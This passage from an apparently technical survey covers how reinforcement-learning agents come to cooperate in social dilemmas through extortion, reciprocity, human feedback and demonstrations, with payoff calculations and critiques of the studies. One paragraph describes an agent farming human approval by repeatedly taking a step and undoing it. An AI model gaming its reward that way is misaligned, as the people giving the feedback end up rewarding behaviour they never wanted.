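| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 80% |
| **Only the co-player defected** | 50% |
| **Only the extortioner defected** | 30% |
| **Both defected** | 0% |

The long-run payoffs then depend on how often the co-player cooperates.

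| Co-player cooperates | Extortioner earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 0 | 0 |
| **Half the time** | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **Always** | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A co-player that learns from its own rewards will end up always cooperating, because that earns it 0.8, the most it can get. The extortioner then earns 2.4, more than the 2 each player would earn from mutual cooperation. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that if the multiple is 1 instead of 3, the strategy becomes tit-for-tat and both players earn the same.

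Extortion can also work on people. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, an extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortioners had a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

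Two players with fixed extortion strategies both earn zero, because that is the only way each can earn three times as much as the other. But if both can still learn, each has a reason to cooperate more, because its opponent rewards it for doing so.

### Diverse co-players can be enough

Meulemans and colleagues argued in 2025 that mutual extortion explains why learning-aware agents come to cooperate. A learning-aware agent first learns to extort ordinary learners. When two such agents meet, their attempts to extort each other make both more cooperative. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can come to cooperate in the same way without any special learning rule.

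Weis and colleagues trained agents in 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents were neural networks with memory, which can adapt to a co-player during a game without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. The payoffs were 1 each if both agents cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, it received 2 and the other received −1.

Each agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they had from how it played.

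Agents trained with independent actor-critic learning came to cooperate with each other. So did agents that used a new method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict the course of the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing an action.

With both methods, either of two changes made cooperation collapse into mutual defection. One was to remove the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. The other was to tell each agent at the start whether it faced a learner or a fixed strategy and, if the strategy was fixed, its probabilities. Agents then had no need to adapt during the game and could defect whenever they met another learner.

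Weis and colleagues also tested each step from adaptation to cooperation separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best response, so it behaved like an ordinary learner, but within a single game.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the frozen agent while taking a larger share of the rewards. Extortion did not always earn more than full cooperation. The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 per round, whereas an actor-critic agent in the same test earned about 1.25.

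Finally, Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had learned to extort and let both continue learning. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and training reinforced the change until the PPI agents cooperated. Actor-critic agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The evidence that mutual extortion leads to cooperation is therefore weaker for actor-critic agents, even though they did learn to cooperate when trained against the full mixture of opponents.

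Weis and colleagues suggest that this could be a practical way to get language models to cooperate, since they already learn in context and have seen many kinds of behaviour in training. But they tested only small networks in one two-player game. Piche and colleagues trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the models became greedy even when they also played against earlier versions of themselves. Those opponents may not have been varied enough, or the mechanism may not work in language models. Neither study tested these explanations.

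### Learners that reciprocate directly

Another approach is to build reciprocity into the agent. Zhou and colleagues' agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of favours and harms:

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + (effect of the co-player's action on the agent) − (effect of the agent's action on the co-player)

Each effect is the expected return after the action minus the average expected return over the actions that the player might have taken. At each step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the previous balance times the effect of its own action on the co-player. If the balance is 2, an action that benefits the co-player by 1.5 adds 3 to the agent's reward, and one that harms the co-player by 1.5 subtracts 3. If the balance is −2, the signs are reversed. Repaying a favour also reduces the balance, so the agent does not repay the same favour indefinitely.

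In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Reciprocator earned −1.03 against an ordinary learner, which earned −1.06. Both did almost as well as under full cooperation, whereas the results of M-FOS and LOLA were lopsided. Against M-FOS, the Reciprocator earned −1.06 and M-FOS earned −0.98, so M-FOS exploited it only slightly. In Coins, Reciprocators also taught ordinary learners to take more coins of their own colour.

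When Zhou and colleagues trained agents on sampled games instead of exact returns, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation went up and down. Once the ordinary learner cooperated predictably, its actions matched what the Reciprocator expected, so they no longer counted as favours. The Reciprocator then exploited the learner until the balance changed again. The method also requires agents to see each other's rewards, and researchers have to choose how much weight to give the extra reward.

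Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid the need to see a co-player's rewards by having the agent imagine itself in the co-player's position. The agent predicts how the co-player will respond to each of its actions, then uses its own value estimates to judge what the outcome would be worth with the roles reversed:

Q_C = Q(own action, co-player's action) + α Q(predicted response, own action)

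In a single round of their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that expects its co-player to cooperate values cooperating at 3 + 3α and defecting at 4, so it should cooperate if α is above 1/3. This works much like a prosocial reward and is equally open to exploitation. Against an ordinary PPO learner, the agent received 0.7 per round and the learner 3.7.

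The full method therefore also learns a hostile policy, by subtracting the imagined value instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating. If the co-player's actions keep leaving the agent worse off than cooperative ones would, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then tries cooperation again. Lerer and Peysakhovich had used a similar switch, but their agents needed policies trained in advance.

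The table shows the total reward of both players when a PPO learner was paired with a copy of itself or with a switching agent. The switching agent either used fixed policies trained in advance or was still learning.

| | PPO with itself | With trained agent | With learning agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
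| **Traveler's dilemma** | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10, and each does best by slightly undercutting the other. Even in this game, an agent that was still learning could get its co-player to cooperate more.

Switching helped less in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where the main difficulty is dividing the work. An agent that always used its cooperative policy achieved an average total of 18 with a PPO learner, compared with 16 for a switching agent and 14 for two PPO learners. Results varied a lot between runs, however. The switching agent often zapped its partner, which removes the partner from play for five rounds and leaves less labour for cleaning.

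### Larger groups

Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because an agent then knows who defected and can direct its punishment at that player. In a larger group, retaliation may also hurt agents that have been cooperating. The method of Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gives several agents the same cooperative example to follow. They placed one ordinary learner with four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. Each imitator receives an extra reward of

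−(N_imitator − N_learner)²

where *N* measures how helpful each has recently been. In one version, the researchers defined helpfulness themselves, for example by how much waste an agent removed. In the other, a neural network estimated how the ordinary learner's actions affected the imitator's own future rewards. The imitator then used the same network to judge its own actions, which assumes that both have the same role in the game.

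If the ordinary learner behaves selfishly, the imitators soon do the same and everyone earns less, including the learner. In Cleanup, the learner came to lead regular trips to the river, and the imitators joined in. Groups with imitators earned much more than groups of ordinary learners in both games. When Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators and put several copies of the trained learner together, cooperation quickly declined as the copies continued to learn. Imitators that copied the learner's actions but did not match its helpfulness did no better than selfish agents.

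Four of the five agents had the built-in motive to reciprocate, so the experiment does not show whether a few imitators could change a group of mostly ordinary learners. Imitators also did worse in Coins than Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agents. Eccles and colleagues think this is because a switch between two distinct policies gives a co-player a clearer signal than a gradual change in helpfulness.

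*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that advantage alignment can also be extended to larger groups by adding one term for each co-player. Duque and colleagues used advantage alignment to train agents for the seven-player game Commons Harvest, then tested five copies of the best agent alongside two agents that tried to exploit them. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative method. The researchers selected the best agent from ten training runs for each method, so these scores do not show how reliably the training works.

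## Human feedback given while the agents learn

A person who watches agents train can respond to what the agents actually do, whereas reward shaping requires a designer to foresee how they will behave. In evaluative feedback, the person signals during training whether the behaviour they just saw was good or bad. The signal can be as simple as a key press, so the person doesn't need to write code or be good at the task.

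Human feedback is useful because ordinary rewards are often rare and late. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) uses chess as an example. A program that learns from wins and losses gets no reward until the game ends, whereas a person can judge a move soon after seeing it. But people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

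### How approval enters learning

The simplest method adds the person's signal *h* to the reward:

r′ = r + h

Here *h* might be 1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 when the person does nothing. The agent learns as usual, trying to collect as much approval as it can over time. If the person approves of a good step but does not object when the agent undoes it, the agent can earn more approval by repeatedly taking the step and undoing it, just as it could with a plain bonus for walking to the river in Cleanup.

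*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, trains an agent from a person's feedback instead of the environment's reward. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts how much the person would approve of action *a* in state *s*, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris, an agent trained this way cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game.

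A TAMER agent chooses the action it predicts a person will approve of now, rather than adding up approval over time. Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that this is enough because a person who judges an action has already considered its long-term effects. The agent learns nothing when the person gives no feedback, because the person may have stopped paying attention. It also has to keep updating its predictions, since people probably expect more as the agent improves.

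*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to predict a trainer's approval from screen images. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes to play the Atari game Bowling, typically giving around 1,000 feedback signals. Every agent at least matched its trainer's score, and six did better. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time, probably because the game gives few rewards. The comparison doesn't count earlier training, in which part of the network learned to compress game images from random play.

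Learning from approval alone can also limit how well an agent eventually performs. In an earlier test by Knox and Stone, TAMER agents learned quickly, but many agents that learned from the environment's reward eventually overtook them. In their 2010 paper, Knox and Stone therefore tried eight ways of combining the two signals. One added the predicted approval to the reward, and another let the TAMER model choose the action with a certain probability. In both, they reduced the influence of approval by 2% after every episode, leaving 13% of it after 100 episodes, so that the policies that were best under the environment's reward would still be best in the end. Several combinations did better than either signal alone.

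Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used a similar method with neural networks. Their agent learns the expected return Q and the predicted approval H separately, and takes the action with the highest value of

α_Q Q(s, a) + α_H H(s, a)

The weight on approval, α_H, falls by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

People can also comment in words, which can carry information that a key press cannot, and a language model can turn these comments into new reward terms. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating different kinds of feedback as interchangeable, because a person may be objecting to one action, to a mistaken idea of the goal or to unwanted help. If several agents all receive the same +1, the signal also does not show whose action earned it, which is the credit assignment problem of a shared reward.

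### Late, missing and mistaken signals

Feedback usually arrives some time after the action it refers to. In Bowling, people tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the relevant action. Warnell and colleagues therefore applied each signal to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, or about 76 steps at 20 steps per second. Agents trained this way did better than agents that applied the signals mainly to the last second or so.

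Arakawa and colleagues tested how much such problems matter in a small maze, using a program in place of the person. The program gave positive signals for moves towards the goal and negative signals for all others. In the tests with delay, only 30% of the signals arrived at once, while 60% came one step late and 10% two steps late. An agent that applied each signal to its latest action would therefore apply 70% of them to the wrong one. Adding the signals to the reward improved on ordinary deep Q-learning when there was no delay, but the advantage disappeared when signals came late.

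The program could also skip feedback on some moves or stop giving it early. Every method performed worse when feedback was less frequent. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, agents that relied on predicted approval alone stopped improving, while agents that combined it with the environment's reward continued to learn. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car using a camera and software that interpreted a person's facial expressions. The software confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to navigate a maze.

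All these tests used a single learner. In a group, late feedback can reach an agent after its co-player has started doing something else, so praise for cooperating may arrive while the agent is acting alone.

### One observer and two cannons

Verma and Acar (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, tested feedback on two independent learners in Space Cannons, a video game they built. Each agent controls a cannon at the bottom of the screen. The cannons fire continuously, so the agents only have to aim. A new enemy spaceship appears every three seconds and flies downwards. Destroying a ship takes 160 hits, and one cannon can rarely land that many before the ship gets past. So when several ships are on the screen, the agents have to choose the same one, much as in the coordination game.

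If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the shares of the hits that the two agents contributed, agent *i* receives

Rᵢ = 20 (1 − |c₁ − c₂|) cᵢ

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the term in brackets is 0.8, so the agents receive 9.6 and 6.4. The table shows how the rewards change with the split.

| Shares of the hits | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% and 50%** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **60% and 40%** | 9.6 | 6.4 | 16 |
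| **80% and 20%** | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| **100% and 0%** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent earns the most from a ship when both contribute equally. Neither gains by taking a larger share of the hits or by leaving the work to its partner, so there is no incentive to defect.

The agents were deep Q-learners that saw only the screen. A volunteer watched them and pressed a key whenever they seemed to be cooperating, which added 1 to their reward at that moment. To deal with delay and fatigue, Verma and Acar slowed the game, and slowed it further after the first signal so that the volunteer could check whether the agents were still cooperating. They also allowed breaks, and paused the game for 1.5 seconds after each ship was destroyed because the volunteer was slow to release the key.

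The observer gave feedback during the first 60 of 150 games. Verma and Acar saved the agents after every ten games and later continued training from each saved point without feedback, which let them compare agents that had received 10 to 60 games of feedback. With 10 or 20 games of feedback, the agents did about as well as agents that had received none. With 30 or more, they did better, and with 60 their average reward was almost twice as high. Feedback also helped more than recorded human play did.

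A likely reason is that the observer's signals came earlier than the game's rewards. The game gives a reward only when the agents destroy a ship, which they rarely do while aiming at random. The observer could approve as soon as both cannons pointed at the same ship.

However, the evidence is thin because all six results come from one observer and one training run. If the agents happened to learn something useful between games 20 and 30, that would have improved every later result as well. Verma and Acar report repeating the demonstration experiment with different starting weights, but they do not report repeating this one. They also do not say whether the average reward includes the observer's bonuses, although the observer gave none after game 60.

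The experiment also doesn't show that the signals had to come from a person. The game already records which cannon hits which ship, so a program could have added 1 whenever both cannons hit the same ship. A comparison with such a program would show whether human judgement contributed anything beyond more frequent rewards.

### Comments turned into rewards

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, used far fewer but more detailed signals. In a version of Overcooked, three agents had to chop the right vegetables, put them on one plate and deliver the salad. Each agent could see only the five-by-five area around it. All three received the same reward, most of which was the 200 points for delivering the correct salad. They learned by independent PPO and could choose high-level actions such as fetching a tomato.

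Training paused after every 5,000 episodes, and a person watched recordings of the agents and commented on them. There were at most five rounds of comments. A language model, GPT-4o, worked out which agent each comment was about and chose a suitable reward formula. For example, if the person said that the red chef should get the onion, that agent received an extra reward that increased as it moved closer to the onion:

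−(distance between the agent and the onion)

Such a comment makes rewards more frequent and also selects one way to divide the work. Any of the three agents could fetch the onion, so several divisions are equally good. A person can pick one by addressing the comment to a single agent, but not by giving all three the same +1.

Each agent learns from a weighted sum of the game's reward and all the terms added so far. When a comment adds the *M*th term, that term's weight starts at 1/M. The weight of each earlier term *m* is multiplied by α^(M − m), where α is below 1, so the weights of older terms shrink faster. All the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. If the agent's return under the original reward has improved, the newest term's weight rises by a fixed amount β. Otherwise it falls by β, but not below zero.

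Suppose α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. At the first comment, the weight of the game's reward falls from 1 to 0.9, and the new term starts with a weight of 0.5. Scaling changes these weights to 0.64 and 0.36. The new term's weight then rises to 0.46 if the agent has improved, or falls to 0.26 if it has not. The game's reward loses weight fastest under this rule because it is the oldest item in the list, but the method still uses it to evaluate every comment.

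Judging a comment by the progress that follows it is imperfect because learners often improve with practice anyway, so a useless comment can get credit. Wang and colleagues prove that bad comments can cause only a limited loss, but their proof assumes that agents always learn a nearly optimal policy for their current reward. Independent learners often fail to do this, even in the climbing game.

Agents that received human comments did better than independent PPO, MAPPO and a method designed for whole actions across three kitchens and two recipes. In one comparison, which used a kitchen divided by a counter and a salad with three ingredients, Wang and colleagues also tried three extra rewards they had designed before training. The table shows average returns over three runs.

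| | After 400 iterations | After 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent PPO** | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| **Reward for picking up or chopping** | 68.9 | 94.9 |
| **Reward for reaching the knife with food** | 1.1 | 34.5 |
| **Reward for chopping after reaching the knife** | 10.8 | 33.8 |
| **Human comments** | 164.8 | not reported |

The last of the designed rewards was meant to come closest to ideal coordination, but it did little better than no extra reward. Wang and colleagues explain that rewards designed in advance could make several agents crowd around the same object. A person who saw this could tell them to separate.

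Another set of tests removed parts of the method, using the same kitchen and recipe.

| | Average return |
|---|---|
| **Comments only at the start of training** | 43.1 |
| **Comments not sorted by the language model** | 45.3 |
| **Sorted comments, but no adjustment of weights** | 68.7 |
| **Full method** | 102.7 |

Repeated comments, sorting and adjusted weights all seem to matter. But the full method scores 102.7 in this comparison and 164.8 in the other, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both scores are far above the 27.4 of independent PPO, so the comments clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. They also do not report how many people gave feedback.

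To test misleading feedback, the researchers told poorly coordinated agents that they had made two salads and had nothing to improve. These agents performed only slightly worse than independent PPO. This is a mild test, since empty praise gives agents no wrong instruction to follow. Telling two agents to fetch the same onion would be a harder test.

In a further test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro reviewed the recordings in place of a person. Its advice was vague, such as to improve coordination, and didn't mention that the agents were using the wrong vegetables and not cutting them. Its comments helped little. The model dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about what current models could do.

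The method also worked in simulated five-a-side football against a built-in opponent. After watching a minute of play, a person could suggest, for instance, that players run into space. Teams trained with such comments won more often than teams trained by the other methods.

### Language models that take over the controls

In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) guided agents by overriding their actions. The agents were three planes that had to collect water and put out a forest fire. Every 300 steps, a language model could give each plane a destination and steer it there. The planes learned from these flights as well as from their own choices.

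The instructions came either from a fixed rule that sent each plane to its nearest fire or from a second language model that stood in for a human firefighter and wrote a strategy in ordinary language. The table shows average rewards per episode with two small models in control.

| | Pharia-1 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rule** | 438 | 376 |
| **Simulated firefighter** | 372 | 331 |

Without guidance, the planes earned 238. Siedler and Gemp write in the abstract that the free-form instructions had the stronger effect, but in these results the fixed rule did better with both models. The planes also put out more burning trees under the fixed rule.

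The higher rewards may partly reflect the language model's steering rather than what the planes learned. The model typically steered them for about 200 of every 300 steps, and the scores appear to include those steps. To measure learning separately, the researchers would have to test the planes without guidance. The planes also shared one policy and trained it together, so they were not independent learners.

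### Guiding one agent

One person cannot give feedback on every agent in a large group. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether guiding a single agent could be enough. They gave one agent an additional goal and left the rest of the team to adapt. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own and exchange limited hints, the additional goal was to follow a convention used by human players.

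Liu and colleagues use diagrams to show whose decisions depend on whose. Without guidance, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the dependencies form a loop. Guidance can break the loop because a guided agent is a more predictable partner for the others to adapt to. The analysis assumes researchers know these dependencies, which may be hard to establish outside a simulation.

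The guided agent had an extra network that combined its observations with a measure of progress towards the additional goal. In a navigation task, independent Q-learners with one guided agent did about as well as value decomposition networks, which train centrally. In Hanabi, independent learners with one guided agent matched or beat centralised methods. An agent rewarded for the additional goal but without the extra network also achieved that goal, but its team did worse at the main task. When the researchers guided every agent, teams did the main task about equally well but often failed to achieve the additional goals.

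These results resemble those in the stag hunt, where one prosocial agent could lead a selfish partner to the better equilibrium. In both, the guided agent helps its partners choose among outcomes that are already stable. Liu and colleagues tested only teams with a shared reward, and their method requires that the additional goal not conflict with the team's task. Their guidance was a reward written in advance, not feedback from a person watching the agents learn.

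### Approval in a social dilemma

In all these experiments, the agents can gain by working together and have little or no reason to defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, feedback would have to overcome a stronger incentive to defect. The calculations below are for that case and are not experimental results.

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an observer adds a bonus *x* each time an agent cooperates. The table shows what the agent choosing the row receives.

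| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + x | x |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Cooperation is dominant only if the bonus *x* for cooperating is greater than 2. With a bonus of 1, as in Space Cannons, an agent facing a cooperator earns 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 1 either way. If *x* is between 1 and 2, the dilemma becomes a game of chicken.

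Disapproval helps, but the signals may still be too weak to favor cooperation. If the observer gives 1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, both actions earn 4 against a cooperator. If the agent misreads 15% of these signals, as the robot car did, the average signal shrinks to 0.7 or −0.7. Cooperating then earns 3.7 and defecting earns 4.3, so defecting is again the better choice.

It also matters what the observer approves of. In Space Cannons, the observer pressed the key when both agents were cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a bonus would raise the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3 + x but leave a lone cooperator with 0. A bonus above 2 would then create a stag hunt, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the co-player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is better when

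p > 1/(x − 1)

With a bonus of 3, the co-player has to cooperate more than half the time. Two agents that have settled on defection and explore 10% of the time will each cooperate by accident in 5% of rounds. Both will cooperate in only one round in 400, so the observer will rarely have anything to approve of.

A sufficiently large bonus for each cooperative act avoids this problem, but only while it lasts. Suppose two Q-learners without memory have received a bonus of 3 and now value cooperating at 6 and defecting at 5. When the bonus stops, cooperating with a cooperator earns only 3. At a learning rate of 0.1, each agent's estimate for cooperating drops below 5 after four rounds, and both switch to defecting.

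Cooperation can outlast the bonus if the agents remember earlier rounds and have learned to reciprocate. With these payoffs, for example, grim trigger is stable without the bonus at discount factors above 1/2, as long as exploration does not cause too many accidental defections.

A large bonus for every cooperative act makes cooperating worthwhile even with a defector, so agents have no reason to retaliate and don't learn to reciprocate. An observer who wanted cooperation to last would also have to reward agents for defecting in response to a defection. That takes more understanding than pressing a key whenever the agents seem to be cooperating.

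The methods for combining approval with the environment's reward would also produce different behavior here. A pure TAMER agent ignores the payoffs, so it could keep cooperating after the observer leaves, but a selfish co-player could then exploit it. If the influence of approval fades, as Knox and Stone recommend, the agent goes back to learning from the payoffs alone. This protects a single learner from bad feedback, much as the guarantee of potential-based shaping does, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it gives the agent a reason to defect again.

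Under M3HF's weighting rule, advice to cooperate would gain weight if two defectors both followed it, because each agent's original payoff would rise from 1 to 3. If only one followed it, that agent's payoff would fall from 1 to 0, and the advice would lose weight for that agent.

Researchers could adapt Space Cannons to test some of these predictions. Verma and Acar suggest adding weaker enemies that one agent can destroy alone, which would turn the game into a stag hunt. The game could be made a prisoner's dilemma by giving each agent a penalty for its shots and splitting the reward for every destroyed ship equally, provided that the penalty is larger than the agent's own share of the reward from those shots but smaller than the pair's total.

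## Human demonstrations and recorded human play

An observer who rewards cooperation has to wait until the agents happen to cooperate. A demonstration, which is a recording of how a person or a stand-in for one behaved, can show the agents cooperation before they have managed it themselves. Agents can use demonstrations as extra experience, as lessons in a strategy such as tit-for-tat, or as evidence of which convention a group already follows.

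The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. The training does not use rewards, so the policy has no way to improve on the person it copies, and its predictions become unreliable in situations the recordings do not cover. Most of the methods below therefore combine recordings with reinforcement learning.

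### Recordings as extra experience

In a second experiment with Space Cannons, a game in which two cannons must aim at the same ship, Verma and Acar recorded two volunteers playing together. The volunteers could not talk during the game because the agents could not communicate either. The recording contained up to 200,000 steps, each with the screen, the actions, the rewards and the next screen.

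A deep Q-learner normally stores its own past steps and updates its estimates from random samples of them. Verma and Acar added a second store of steps from recorded human play and trained agents for 150 games. Agents that drew half their samples from each store earned somewhat more than agents that used only their own experience, and runs with different starting weights gave similar results. Agents that learned only from the recordings never learned to cooperate.

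Verma and Acar trained agents by applying ordinary Q-learning to steps that people had played, using the rewards the game had given at the time. They call this method inverse reinforcement learning, but that term normally means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, which their agents did not do.

The recordings probably helped because they showed many ships being destroyed, which agents aiming at random rarely achieve. Verma and Acar suggest that recordings alone failed because they showed too few of the situations that unskilled agents get into. A more specific explanation is that the Q-learning target uses the highest estimate among all available actions, including actions that the volunteers never took. Suppose the volunteers always turned left in some situation, which is worth 4, while the network wrongly estimates that turning right is worth 9. An agent that plays for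 itself will turn right, receive less than expected and lower its estimate, but an agent that only studies recordings will keep using the 9 because it never sees the result of turning right.

### One demonstrator for a whole team

Two volunteers who demonstrate together first have to coordinate with each other. A single person who controls the whole team avoids this problem but creates another, because that person sees more than any one agent will. Banerjee, Vittanala and Taylor (2019), in *Team learning from human demonstration with coordination confidence*, illustrate the second problem with two agents that each choose between two actions. The table shows what a demonstrator did in five situations. The last column gives the chance that both agents match the demonstrator's choices if each agent picks each action as often as the demonstrator did in the situations that look the same to that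 agent.

| First agent sees | Second agent sees | Demonstrated actions | Chance of repeating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | 2 and 2 | 67% |
| **A** | B | 1 and 2 | 17% |
| **A** | C | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| **B** | A | 1 and 2 | 100% |
| **B** | B | 1 and 1 | 50% |

When the first agent saw A, the demonstrator chose action 1 for it one time in three. When the second agent saw B, the demonstrator chose action 2 for it half the time. The second row requires both choices together, which has a probability of 1/6. The agents would do better there by choosing at random.

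Banerjee and colleagues let each agent study the full recording before training and calculate how far it can trust the demonstration in each situation. This coordination confidence is

θ = 1 − d/√2

where *d* is the average distance between two predictions of the team's actions. One prediction combines what the agents would do separately, and the other uses everything the demonstrator saw. The largest possible distance is √2. For the first agent, θ is about 0.55 when it sees A and 0.75 when it sees B. With the threshold of 0.7 that Banerjee and colleagues used, the agent would consider following the demonstration only when it sees B. Otherwise it relies on its own estimates. The agents also follow the demonstration less often as training goes on.

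In each of the three test tasks, two agents share a reward. In Furniture Movers, they carry a long object through a corridor and must climb a staircase at the same time, although sometimes only one of them can see it. In Guided Navigation, one agent sees nearby obstacles and the other knows the pair's position, and they move only if both choose the same direction. In Block Dudes, they pass blocks along to build steps up a cliff. A person recorded 10 to 14 successful episodes of each task.

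Independent Q-learners without demonstrations learned Guided Navigation but not the other two tasks, even after three million episodes of Block Dudes. The table shows the average number of steps the demonstrator and the trained teams needed.

| | Demonstrator | Team without confidence measure | Team with confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Furniture Movers** | 42 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| **Guided Navigation** | 19.2 | 21.1 | 20.9 |
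| **Block Dudes** | 87 | 39.9 | 36.7 |

Demonstrations made a large difference, and the confidence measure added a small one. In Block Dudes, the measure slowed the team at first, to 170 steps compared with 80 without it, because the agents often did not rely on the demonstration and had to learn for themselves. Teams with and without the measure became faster than the demonstrator in the two harder tasks but stayed slightly slower in Guided Navigation, perhaps because they kept exploring 5% of the time.

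The method suits small teams because one person can hardly control many agents at once, and the work of calculating the confidence grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Lessons in reciprocity

In all these tasks the agents share a goal, but in a social dilemma a demonstration also has to show them how to respond to a co-player that defects. Rewarding every cooperative act does not teach this, but a demonstrator can show it by retaliating at the right moment. *Learning by Demonstration in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Crandall, Altakrori and Hassan, 2011) tested whether such demonstrations lead to cooperation.

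Their game is a prisoner's dilemma in which agents also have to learn to navigate a grid. Two agents start each round in opposite corners and try to reach each other's starting corner in as few moves as possible. A wall with four gates separates them, and gate 1 is on the shortest route. If only one agent tries gate 1, it gets through and gates 1 to 3 close, so the other has to take a long detour through gate 4. If both try gate 1 at the same time, gates 1 and 2 close and both have to use gate 3. Trying gate 1 therefore counts as defecting, and choosing any other gate counts as cooperating. Each agent's payoff is minus the number of moves on the shortest route available to it.

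| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −16, −16 | −32, −10 |
| **Defect** | −10, −32 | −25, −25 |

Ordinary learners that chose among the four compass directions did worse than mutual defection, because they rarely reached their goals within the 40 moves allowed. When Crandall and colleagues removed unhelpful moves, the learners reached their goals but settled on mutual defection. A more elaborate algorithm, SPaM, cooperated with copies of itself and taught the ordinary learners to cooperate, but it needed information about its co-player's payoffs and which actions counted as cooperation.

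No people took part in the experiment. Three hand-written programs stood in for human teachers:

- The informed teacher played tit-for-tat.
- The uninformed teacher chose between gates 1 and 2 at random in each round.
- The improving teacher began by defecting, shifted to random choices over its next 25 rounds of teaching, and then shifted to tit-for-tat over another 65.

All three teachers walked straight to their chosen gate, so even the uninformed one taught agents to find their way. A teacher controlled its pupil for three to six rounds in a row, then the pupil played alone for 10 to 50, so about five rounds in every 30 were taught. Teaching stopped after 4,000 rounds, and the agents played the last 1,000 on their own.

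Crandall and colleagues compared two kinds of pupil. The first, called Imitator, looks up the most similar situations in its lessons and copies what the teacher did, giving closer matches more weight. The second, MCRL-LbD, begins in the same way but also records how many moves it needed in the current round and the next one after each action. It copies its teacher with probability

0.02 + (1 − φ)³

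and otherwise takes the action that has worked best. Here φ measures how closely its lessons match the present situation. At φ = 0.5 the pupil copies 14.5% of the time, and at φ = 1 only 2% of the time. As lessons accumulate, it therefore relies more and more on its own results.

The table shows how pairs of pupils of the same kind ended up, over ten runs for each combination of teachers.

| Teachers | Pupils that only copied | Pupils that weighed lessons against results |
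|---|---|---|
| **Both informed** | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| **One informed, one uninformed** | Chose gates at random | Cooperated in 9 runs |
| **Both uninformed** | Chose gates at random | Cooperated in 5 runs, defected in 5 |
| **Both improving** | Cooperated in 1 run, defected in 9 | Cooperated in 4 runs, defected in 6 |

The partner's tit-for-tat strategy explains the second row. Defecting against it saves 6 or 7 moves in the current round but adds 15 or 16 in the next. The pupil of the uninformed teacher tried both gates during its lessons, so it could discover this if it kept track of its results. A pupil that only copied kept choosing at random, and its partner repeated each choice one round later. On average they needed about 20.75 moves, as two random players would.

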